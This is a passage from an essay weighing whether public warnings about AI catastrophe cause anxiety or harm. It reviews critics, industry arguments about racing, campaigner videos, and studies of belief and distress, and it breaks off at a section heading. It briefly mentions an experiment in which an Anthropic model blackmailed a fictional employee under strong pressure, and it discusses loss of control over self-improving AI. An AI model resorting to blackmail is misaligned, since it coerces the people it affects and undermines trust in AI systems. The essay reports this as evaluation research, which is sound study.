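Such labels can lead to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines this as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

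It is sometimes fair to give a person's claims less weight. If Owen has announced four catastrophes that never came, his friend may reasonably be more doubtful about the fifth. Fricker is concerned mainly with prejudice against social groups. People who worry about AI, many of them well-paid engineers, don't obviously face such prejudice, but people with mental illnesses do. If Marta's colleagues stopped listening to her views on AI after learning that she had been treated for depression, but still took Ruth's identical views seriously, they would clearly be doing her the kind of injustice Fricker describes.

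After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986, people living on contaminated land complained of exhaustion, headaches and other troubles. Soviet officials and doctors blamed much of this on "radiophobia", an irrational fear of radiation, as the anthropologist Adriana Petryna recounts in *Life Exposed* (2002). Some evidence supported them. In 1991 an international team organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency found widespread anxiety and stress, but no illnesses it could attribute directly to radiation. Later reviews judged damage to mental health to be the accident's largest effect on public health.

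In 1992 doctors reported a sharp rise in thyroid cancer among children in Belarus after the Chernobyl accident. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases in the affected parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. A United Nations scientific committee attributed a substantial share of these cases to milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. So a mother who couldn't sleep for fear of what her child had drunk might have had severe anxiety and also been right that the milk was dangerous.

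"Radiophobia" reasonably described many patients, but it was a poor guide to the danger. Officials had to test the milk to learn whether it was safe. The precedent doesn't show that people who fear AI will turn out to be right, since anxious people have also feared many harmless things. And no instrument measures the danger from a system that nobody has built, which may be why people are so tempted to examine those who worry about it instead.

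### The same move against sceptics and enthusiasts

People who worry about AI, or who expect a lot from it, explain away their opponents in the same way. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens responds to an essay by Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company. Rosenberg had written that people who call AI a bubble, or say its progress has hit a wall, are in the first stage of grief because they fear humans will lose their "cognitive supremacy". Stevens objects that Rosenberg slides from denialism (rejecting established facts) to denial (a way of coping with bad news). He calls this poisoning the well, because it leads readers to distrust the critics before hearing their views.

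Stevens is right about the method, even though one of the claims Rosenberg attacked, that AI had hit a wall, turned out to be wrong. The evidence against that claim is the performance of later systems, which would count just as much whatever the sceptics felt.

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, get a harsher diagnosis. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke argues that any technology as powerful as AI will cause many deaths even if it turns out well, and that people who promote it without much thought for those deaths seem "vaguely psychopathic". He presents this as an impression and says he would side with the accelerationists over the doomers every time. One commenter called the philosophy itself psychopathic. Accelerationists are just as harsh about doomers. Clarke quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls the inner circle of AI doomerism a "Berkeley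 lifestyle grift" and its outer circle young people who believe propaganda.

Someone who applied all these explanations consistently would have to distrust nearly everyone, because worried people would be traumatised or motivated by money, sceptics would be grieving, and enthusiasts would lack a conscience. Andreessen has a financial interest in AI, which is a fair reason to give his assurances less weight, just as Owen's temperament is a reason to give his alarm less weight. But if Andreessen offers an argument that AI can be controlled, Ines should still consider whether it is a good one.

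## Who blames AI warnings for psychological harm, and how they are answered

Marc Andreessen objects to AI doomers' motives, and he also thinks that young people who believe them "ruin their lives". Other critics make similar complaints about what they call alarmist messaging, meaning public warnings of AI catastrophe that they consider exaggerated or needlessly frightening. Some blame activists, while others blame the companies that build AI or the press. Any of these critics could be right about the harm even if AI is as dangerous as the warnings suggest, because a true warning can still make someone ill.

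### Critics who blame advocates

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and François Chollet were responding to messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The Decoder quotes several of these messages, including one member's description of "months of grief" and another's of "troubles to sleep and eat and focus".

LeCun attributes distress about AI catastrophe to helplessness, arguing that prophecies of doom persuade people that catastrophe is inevitable, so they stop looking for ways to prevent it. "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate," he wrote. He allowed that fear can also help by focusing people's energy on solutions. Chollet was more concerned about people abandoning plans, such as saving for retirement. He called both doomers and people who expect an AI paradise "eschatological cults",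 meaning cults preoccupied with the end of the world.

LeCun's explanation applies best to warnings that doom is certain. Someone who hears that catastrophe is likely unless governments act has a reason to write to their representative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with LeCun about claims of certain doom, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". LeCun also complains that a few radicals, paid by "wealthy-yet-terrified donors", have a great deal of influence over regulators, and these campaigners evidently haven't given up. Fear of AI seems to make some people despair and others campaign, and LeCun gives no evidence about which is more common.

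Andreessen's remark was about Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long residency in Berkeley for people who make short videos, which was taking applications in spring 2026. Clarke also quotes Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who promotes accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, predicting that such efforts would "cause mass anxiety that is more dangerous than the AI products themselves". This was a guess, since the residency hadn't started. Verdon was also comparing the anxiety with existing products, whereas the organisers are worried about future systems. Someone could agree that anxiety does more harm than chatbots do and still want the public to hear about superintelligence.

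### Newport and "doom trolling"

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, blames the AI companies. His June 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, uses "doom trolling" to mean solemnly describing the harm one's own products will do while acting helpless to prevent it.

Newport was reacting to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that month. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software, and warned that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it. Much of the document is about programmers' productivity, and one section covers how the company could be wrong. But Newport's main objection is that Anthropic described a grim future and then continued working on it.

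Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it could do nothing because less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison is a better argument against building AI than against warning about it, because the scandal would be that Ford kept selling the trucks. If Ford had reason to think they might catch fire, its customers would want to know, and American law would require it to tell the regulator.

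In *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post about the essay, Newport claims that doom trolling damages the mental health of "tens of millions of people". He attributes this harm to repetition, and said in an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that he gets messages from people made miserable by hearing these warnings "again and again". One reader of the blog post, who was just entering adulthood, hoped to live to retire and build model trains without being turned into "gray goo" first.

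Such messages show that some people suffer, but they can't support a figure in the tens of millions, because people who aren't troubled by the warnings have little reason to write to Newport. He goes further in the Times, saying that the harm to mental health "has arguably outweighed the benefits" of AI so far. He measures neither the harm nor the benefits, so this is an opinion. Studies of how warnings affect the people who hear them are better evidence.

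Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, also blames AI leaders, but he thinks they are sincerely anxious and projecting their anxiety onto everyone else. He says people too busy with jobs and families to follow the subject hear about each alarming incident without the qualifications. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI considered GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release. A history of premature alarms is a fair reason to discount the next one. But Sharp also says that "some people are just crazy", which treats the people giving warnings as mentally ill and doesn't help anyone judge their forecasts.

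### Critics who blame the press and film-makers

In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reviews a documentary whose director, Daniel Roher, is about to become a father and asks experts whether it is a good time to have a child. She objects that he presents extreme forecasts alongside mainstream science as though the evidence for them were equal. "The film absorbs the panic rather than investigates it," she writes. She argues that audiences become frightened because nobody on screen challenges what they hear.

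Weiss-Blatt's most useful criticisms are specific. In the film, Roher asks whether anyone taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish replies that it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that the experimenters had put strong pressure on the model and gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result, which a frightened parent should know. She is less fair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, although he has also worked on AI risk for decades.

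In an earlier article for the same site, Weiss-Blatt blames doomers' rhetoric for a different harm, danger to other people. A co-founder of Stop AI, a Californian protest group, allegedly made threats that led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in November 2025. The group said it had expelled him and alerted the police. The matter is serious, but one man's conduct is weak evidence of how most listeners react.

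*A.I. Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out of Control* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Karl Bode, who blames the "ad-based clickbait press" for not explaining that software isn't about to gain human awareness. Newspapers do profit from attention, but Jacob Coxon had warned about systems that can hack and acquire power, which wouldn't require consciousness.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who call the threat to humanity imaginary, trace the fear to the AI industry. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) write that "the anxiety is spreading" and that friends and relatives now come to them for reassurance. They respond with a reading list that starts with Bender and Hanna's own book. The list may well comfort people who haven't heard the sceptics' case, but someone like Hana, the accountant who reads about AI for three hours a night, could easily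 turn it into another compulsion.

### Jensen Huang's complaint is mostly about investment

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, often appears alongside these critics because he attacks the "doomer narrative". Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* quotes him calling it "extremely hurtful". In context, his concern was investment and regulation rather than people's feelings. He went on to say that pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful, and he criticised executives who ask governments for regulations that could "suffocate startups".

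His later statements are similar. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reports his view that "Warning is good, scaring is less good". Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that in July he dismissed talk of the end of humanity as "complete nonsense" and worried that overreaction in Washington would slow AI adoption and make America less competitive.

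Huang came closest to describing harm to individuals in May, when he expressed concern that apocalyptic predictions might persuade graduates not to become software engineers just when the country needs more of them (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). That would be a bad and perhaps expensive career decision, but it isn't a mental health problem. Anyone who cites Huang as saying that AI warnings make people ill is misreporting him.

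### Newport's dilemma

Newport's main argument is that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings:

1. Either AI companies believe that their products might cause a catastrophe, or they don't.
2. If they do, they must stop building them at once and press every other company to stop.
3. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich their shareholders.
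4. So companies that issue such warnings and keep building are behaving monstrously either way.

The usual reply is that a company may believe its warnings and also believe that others will build the technology if it stops. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent if Anthropic closed, because its rivals would carry on. If staying open makes those rivals more careful and lowers the chance to 10 per cent, closing would make everyone less safe. But if staying open speeds up the race and raises the chance to 14 per cent, Anthropic should close. It could sincerely believe its warnings in either case, so their sincerity doesn't settle whether it should stop.

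Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives Anthropic's version of this reply. He calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks Anthropic lowers the overall risk because other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the company's record supports its strategy. However, he is judging his own company, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it. He also says that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Outsiders will find it hard to check this promise, although Anthropic has begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

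Newport rejects this defence. He argues that the chance of somebody else doing wrong doesn't give you a right to do it, and that managing rivalry with China is the government's job. By his account, American biotech companies in the 1990s lobbied for limits rather than rushing to clone people before China could. His moral position is respectable, since a chemist who makes nerve gas can't excuse himself by saying that a sloppier chemist would have taken the job. But his claim that "every reasonable ethical system" would require a company to stop is too strong, because people who judge actions by their results would first ask whether the sloppier chemist would kill more people.

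Some people in the industry keep building AI while asking for a slowdown that applies to everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why: each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither competed. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that survival depends on coordinating to slow down, and Sam Altman, who runs the company, said it might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic had already said that a meaningful pause would require the agreement of several well-resourced labs in several countries, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A public warning may be useful to a company in this position because voters who know about the danger can press governments to impose limits that no company would accept alone.

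The claim that the companies don't believe what they say, which is the other half of the dilemma, became harder to defend in September. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Evan Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Newport now suspects a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation drives the companies, and he says they are "acting outside market interest". If he is right, shareholders' profits can't be the main explanation. He had already told PBS in June that Silicon Valley's culture probably explained more than any commercial motive.

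But an engineer can be sincerely frightened while her employer's publicity department exploits her fear, which is another reason the two halves of the dilemma don't cover every case. The charge of psychological harm also doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere, because they can keep a person awake even if he learns that Amodei meant them.

### What campaigners say about their videos

Non-profit groups have also begun paying for warnings on social media, which they mostly defend as informing the public. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from spring 2026, the British group ControlAI had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel since the start of 2025. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, spoke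 of a "massive awareness gap with the public". The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

Not all the videos mention extinction. Some explain how researchers measure AI's progress. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required participating creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, and videos about automation at work counted towards that share. But some of the people making these videos are open about using fear. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, said that telling stories about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". He said that a video about the Anthropic blackmail experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

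ControlAI sponsored a video by Hank Green, a popular science presenter, though he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. A critic at fromjason.xyz noticed that Green had left out the word "extinction", and asked why he would make the video if he thought his audience needed coddling. Campaigners can therefore expect complaints for softening the danger as well as for naming it.

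Ronny Fernandez, who runs Plz Don't Kill Us with the writer Aella, gives the most candid defence. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, written as ratorthodox, he describes himself as promoting "a kind of mass moral panic". He thinks the danger is real, but uses the term because promoters of earlier panics were also sure they were right, and he wants to hold himself to a higher standard than they did. After an attack on Altman's home in April, he spent eight hours deciding whether to go ahead, and concluded that if private companies are gambling with everyone's lives, people should know. He says he won't tolerate deliberately misleading videos or incitement to violence, and would eventually renounce anyone who kept making careless errors.

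About 60 people took part in July, and each had to post a video every day, on any subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, paid part of the cost. In Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, Fernandez says it takes effort not to run "an indoctrination camp", and that he would encourage videos arguing against the risk. The reporter watched hundreds of the participants' videos and found none that did. When she asked about the charge of manufacturing a grassroots movement, one participant said that it "does fit the technical definition".

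Fernandez worries that bad videos could make viewers reason worse. His standards have a gap because he says much less about the sleeplessness that even good, accurate videos can cause in someone like Daniel.

### When a warning is owed

Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam and thinks it has a one in ten chance of bursting this winter. If she tells the people who live below it, some will lie awake worrying. She should still tell them, because their lives are at stake and they may want to leave or demand repairs. Many would want to know even if they could do nothing. The same argument supports warning the public about AI, if those who give the warning have good grounds. Nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe, but people can vote, protest or refuse to work on dangerous systems.

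Staying silent about a danger can also do harm. One reader of Newport's blog post compared AI companies with the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their products posed grave risks and went to great lengths to hide it. Newport praises a paper in which OpenAI compared AI to electric lighting, writing "What a relief" because nothing in it aroused his emotions. But a company hiding a danger would publish something equally soothing. The following month, OpenAI's chief scientist joined the employees asking the government to support tools for slowing AI down.

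Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic has kept informing the public about risks even when people accuse it of hype or "doomerism". This supports telling people about the danger, but not every way of telling them. The engineer should tell the villagers her estimate of one in ten, but she has no duty to show them a film of their children drowning. Once everyone has heard about the crack, shouting about it under their windows each night informs nobody. Newport's complaint about repetition is therefore stronger than his dilemma. But a public warning reaches both people who have never heard it and people who have heard it a hundred times, and whoever posts it can't choose between them.

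### What each side stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain from it.

| Party | Interest |
|---|---|
| LeCun and Chollet | When they made these remarks, they worked for Meta and Google, which build AI |
| Andreessen | His firm invests in AI companies and runs its own training programme for online creators |
| Verdon | He founded a company that designs AI chips |
| Huang | Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI |
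| Newport and Weiss-Blatt | Both write books criticising technology or the debate about it, and her newsletter is called "AI Panic" |
| Anthropic | Warnings may attract engineers and investors, and regulation may hold back smaller rivals |
| Campaigners | They depend on donors who share their fears |

Some of these interests overlap. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most influential donors to the AI safety movement, were also early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, but saw a "real risk" that many people in the movement were "too cozy" with those companies. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its warning about self-improving AI.

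None of this shows that anyone's claim is false, but a financial interest matters more when people can't check the claim themselves. Most people can't inspect an AI system, so they have good reason to want confirmation from someone with no financial stake in the answer. That applies as much to Huang's assurance that extinction is nonsense as to Amodei's warning that it isn't.

A stake in the outcome can also be a reason not to put someone in charge, even if he is right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that competition, so Karpf doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast the race should go.

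## What the evidence shows about whether AI warnings cause distress

Messages from unhappy readers can't establish whether AI warnings make people ill. For a warning to do the harm critics describe, a person usually has to see it, come to think catastrophe is more likely, become distressed, and stay distressed long enough to damage their sleep, work or relationships. Researchers have studied how warnings affect people's beliefs in several experiments, but they have much less evidence about distress and the least about lasting impairment.

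Studies of belief are only indirect evidence about harm, because a warning can harm someone without changing what he believes. Daniel long ago put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in ten, but a new headline can still keep him awake by reminding him of it. A warning can also change someone's belief without distressing her, as Ruth's case shows.

### From warning to belief

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online studies in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five news items or none. The items described AI as a threat to human existence, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. Reading about the existential threat raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point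 scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They found no consistent sign that it does, and they conclude that concerns about alarmist coverage "may be exaggerated". Defenders of AI warnings could easily misuse that phrase, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether such talk causes distress. They asked about feelings toward AI in the second study, but the article gives no result for that question and reports no follow-up.

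Other studies asked people to estimate a probability. *Paper Summary*, a forum post about research on the American and Dutch public, reports that 500 people's average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent after they read or watched media items about it. Videos had a larger effect than articles. The researchers didn't examine how long the change lasted.

At the Harvard event mentioned earlier, 89 people gave estimates before and after hearing Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone and answer objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. There was no comparison group,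 and some people may have given a higher number because they had just listened to an hour of discussion about extinction.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. If this pattern holds generally, the hundredth warning a person hears changes their beliefs much less than the first. Cal Newport blames repetition for the harm. If he is right, repetition probably causes harm in some way other than by raising people's p(doom).

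Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. After reading it, participants saw AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change, favoured a change by about 37 to 1 for safety testing and by more than 147,000 to 1 for AI's effect on society.

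Hou and colleagues' results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed participants' belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is the belief most relevant to extinction. That may be because they used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. They didn't measure emotion.

### From belief to distress

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring distress. Researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either platforms where AI agents talk to one another or uses of AI that centre on people. Those who read about the platforms saw AI as more of a threat to human existence, and general anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern. The effect on perceived threat came largely from heavy users of AI.

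Reading about AI can probably make some people more anxious about it, at least for a few minutes. An expert's warning that everyone may die might have a stronger effect than this article, which described a new kind of website. With 170 participants, the difference between heavy and light users could also be due to chance. Someone can also score higher on an AI anxiety questionnaire and still go about their day as usual.

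*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* reports a randomised experiment with 314 people, in which stories of AI controlling humans made participants more anxious about losing their jobs to AI. They hadn't lost a job, so the stories alone raised the anxiety. The experiment didn't measure distress about AI catastrophe, but it makes it more plausible that stories of extinction could raise fear of extinction.

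In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate messages, emotional letters written by AI and personalised around family ties raised people's emotional engagement but didn't make them more likely to act. If warnings about AI work the same way, they will make some readers feel bad without prompting the action that might justify it.

None of these experiments shows that a warning caused lasting impairment. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and the Harvard survey included no questions about whether participants could sleep or work, and reported no follow-up. They therefore can't establish whether AI warnings make people ill or are harmless.

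### Surveys and social media

Surveys reach more people, but most combine fear of extinction with other worries, as the Thriveworks figure of one American in four does. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* follows Newport's charge with a Gallup finding that 48 per cent of Generation Z workers think AI's risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits. A young accountant could agree because she expects fewer accounting jobs, without being anxious or having heard of superintelligence.

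Surveys taken at one time also can't show what caused what. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports one such survey of members of the public in Saudi Arabia. If a survey found that the most frightened people read the most warnings, the warnings might have frightened them, or they might have looked for warnings because they were already frightened. Loneliness could also lead to both, since lonely people may spend more time online and tend to view AI less favourably.

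*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search a much larger body of material, 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and found about 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model labelled 40,959 of these (about 7 per cent) as "AI-Induced Anxiety and Existential Distress".

That number is based on posts about fear of losing a career as well as "existential threat narratives", and one person can write many posts. The researchers drew the posts from the 1,000 communities where complaints about AI were most common, and Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the public. When Rowe and colleagues checked a sample of the posts that the model had picked out as describing harm, only 70 per cent did, though a later step removed some of the errors. The category is defined as distress "triggered" by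 exposure to technological change and frightening stories, but that wording came from the model's summary of what people wrote, and nobody tested whether the stories caused the distress.

Individual posts are sometimes more informative. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a younger user whose anxiety, by their own account, escalated after they encountered discussion of AI risk, including experts talking about extinction. The user panicked about the future, feared for family members and felt that life had lost its meaning. But the user was apparently already somewhat anxious, and nobody can know whether the anxiety would have escalated without the warnings.

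### The messages from PauseAI

The testimony critics cite most directly comes from the PauseAI chat group. Besides messages about grief and trouble sleeping, according to The Decoder, one member wrote of panicking for six months "to save my family", and another of being "really anxious" and close to depression. If these accounts are honest, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, some people who believe in the danger have trouble eating, sleeping and concentrating, which is closer to impairment than anything the experiments measured.

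The messages can't show how common this is. People join PauseAI because AI worries them, so the group will contain a higher share of frightened people than the public does. An X user called Angantýr also chose which messages to share, and described their writers as victims of a "malicious ideology". Someone who wanted to show a cheerful group could presumably have picked other messages. Angantýr acknowledged that the ideas didn't affect everyone in the group the same way, and one of the quoted members reminded the others that "experts are wrong all the time".

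The messages also don't show that campaigning made these people worse. Some may have already been frightened and joined to do something about it, and having company and a task might have helped them. PauseAI could find out by asking new members about their sleep and mood when they join and again six months later.

### Self-harm and violence

Newspapers have reported suicides and attacks connected with AI, but the connection is often something other than fear of catastrophe. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life. Even if a court accepted that allegation, it would not be evidence about whether public warnings cause distress.

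In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man who had become extremely anxious about climate change, rather than AI, had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. His widow blamed the chatbot. The case suggests that dread of a global disaster can accompany a fatal crisis, but a newspaper report isn't enough to separate the effects of the dread, the chatbot and whatever else was happening in his life.

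The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is the incident most likely to come up in arguments about AI warnings and violence. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the accused man appeared in court on 8 July, when information about his mental health came out and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, so no court had yet established that he threw the device, or why. The threats that led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025 are also allegations.

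If a court found that a man attacked an AI company because he believed it would kill everyone, his belief would be only part of the explanation. Millions of people share that belief and haven't attacked anybody, so the explanation would also have to include whatever set him apart. Even so, people who warn about AI would have a reason to condemn violence clearly and avoid language that might encourage it.

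### What disaster news and fear appeals suggest

Research on other frightening messages gives some idea of how AI warnings are likely to affect people. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014) surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing. People who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day in the week after the attack reported more acute stress than people who had been directly exposed to the bombing. This is a correlation, and people who were already upset may have followed more of the coverage.

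A later study by Thompson and colleagues (2019) followed more than 4,000 people for three years and found evidence of a cycle. Those who saw more coverage of the Boston bombing had more stress symptoms, which predicted more worry about future attacks. They then watched more coverage of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando and were more distressed by it. Hana's three hours a night of reading about AI could be part of a similar cycle.

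In a small experiment, Johnston and Davey (1997) showed people 14 minutes of television news edited to be negative, neutral or positive. Those who saw the negative version became sadder and more anxious, and were more inclined to catastrophize about personal worries unrelated to the news. A warning about AI might also make someone worry more that evening about unrelated problems, such as their mortgage.

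Public health campaigns have long used fear to change behaviour, for instance to get people to stop smoking. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies of such "fear appeals" with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included advice on what to do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. But these findings are about persuasion, so a message that got someone to stop smoking would count as a success even if it also caused them distress.

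According to a theory by the communication scholar Kim Witte, people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they see something they can do. If they see nothing they can do, they try to reduce the fear instead, often by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. Most people can do little about AI, so many may avoid the subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public action partly because people avoid thoughts of their own death, and they want campaigners to talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

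It seems likely that most people who see an AI warning briefly feel uneasy or ignore it, while a minority who are already anxious, or who follow the news for hours a day, are much more affected. This is an inference from evidence about bombings, television and smoking. Bombing coverage shows real injuries, whereas AI warnings mostly consist of people talking about the future, so each hour of exposure may well have less effect. But AI warnings may continue for years, while coverage of a bombing dies down within weeks.

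### Whether talk of illness adds to illness

In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that campaigns to raise awareness of mental health may be one reason more people report mental health problems. They called this the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Some of the increase would come from people recognising real problems they used to overlook. But others might learn to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder, and then behave in ways that make it worse.

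Suppose Daniel reads that lying awake over AI is a symptom of a condition called "AI anxiety". He starts to watch himself for other symptoms, tells his wife he is ill, and stops seeing a friend who likes to talk about AI. If avoiding his friend makes him lonelier and more frightened, the label has added to his distress. If he feels no worse but now ticks "anxiety disorder" on a survey, the label has only raised the number of reported cases.

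There is some evidence that well-meant lessons can do harm. In an Australian trial with about 1,000 teenagers (Harvey et al., 2023), pupils who took classes in managing their emotions reported slightly more anxiety and depression afterwards than pupils who had their usual lessons. The classes both drew attention to feelings and taught skills such as mindfulness, so the trial can't show that learning to label distress was responsible, and that hypothesis is still mostly untested.

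If it is right, it applies to treating distress about AI as an illness at least as much as to warning people about AI. An article that tells readers AI is damaging the mental health of tens of millions of people could convince some of them that theirs is damaged too. People who fear AI can have a similar effect on each other by treating dread as proof that someone has understood the danger. But keeping quiet about mental illness would also be risky, because Marta might never learn that she has depression and that doctors can treat it.

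### How surveys can miss serious harm

A harm can be rare among those who see a warning and still affect many people. *Paper Summary* reports that awareness of the risk increased in 40 per cent of participants on average. Suppose that one in 20 of the people whose views change becomes badly distressed, and that one in 20 of those is seriously harmed, for example by losing a job or needing hospital care. The share of all viewers who come to serious harm is then

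0.4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. The last two figures are invented, since nobody has measured them. If 10 million people see the warning, 10,000 of them are seriously harmed. Yet a survey of 1,000 viewers should expect to include only one such person, and has a 37 per cent chance of including none.

| Share of viewers seriously harmed | Number harmed out of 10 million | Expected in a survey of 1,000 | Chance that the survey includes none |
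|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Even if the survey does include the one person, researchers probably won't be able to tell that the warning harmed her, because other people in the sample will be in similar trouble for other reasons. Suppose 2 per cent of people would become seriously impaired over a few months anyway, and the warning raises this to 2.1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a randomised trial would need about

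7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.021 × 0.979) / 0.001² ≈ 315,000

people in each of two groups. (The 7.84 comes from the chosen standard.) The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet could never have revealed a harm like this, even if the researchers had asked about it.

Newport's claim is much easier to check because it is so large. If AI warnings have damaged the mental health of 20 million American adults, they have affected about 7 per cent of the adult population. A trial with a few hundred people in each group would probably detect an effect of that size if it used warnings as frequent as those Newport describes. Researchers who look properly should already be able to find harm on that scale, whereas warnings could harm a few thousand vulnerable people without anyone being able to show it.

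### A study that could settle more of it

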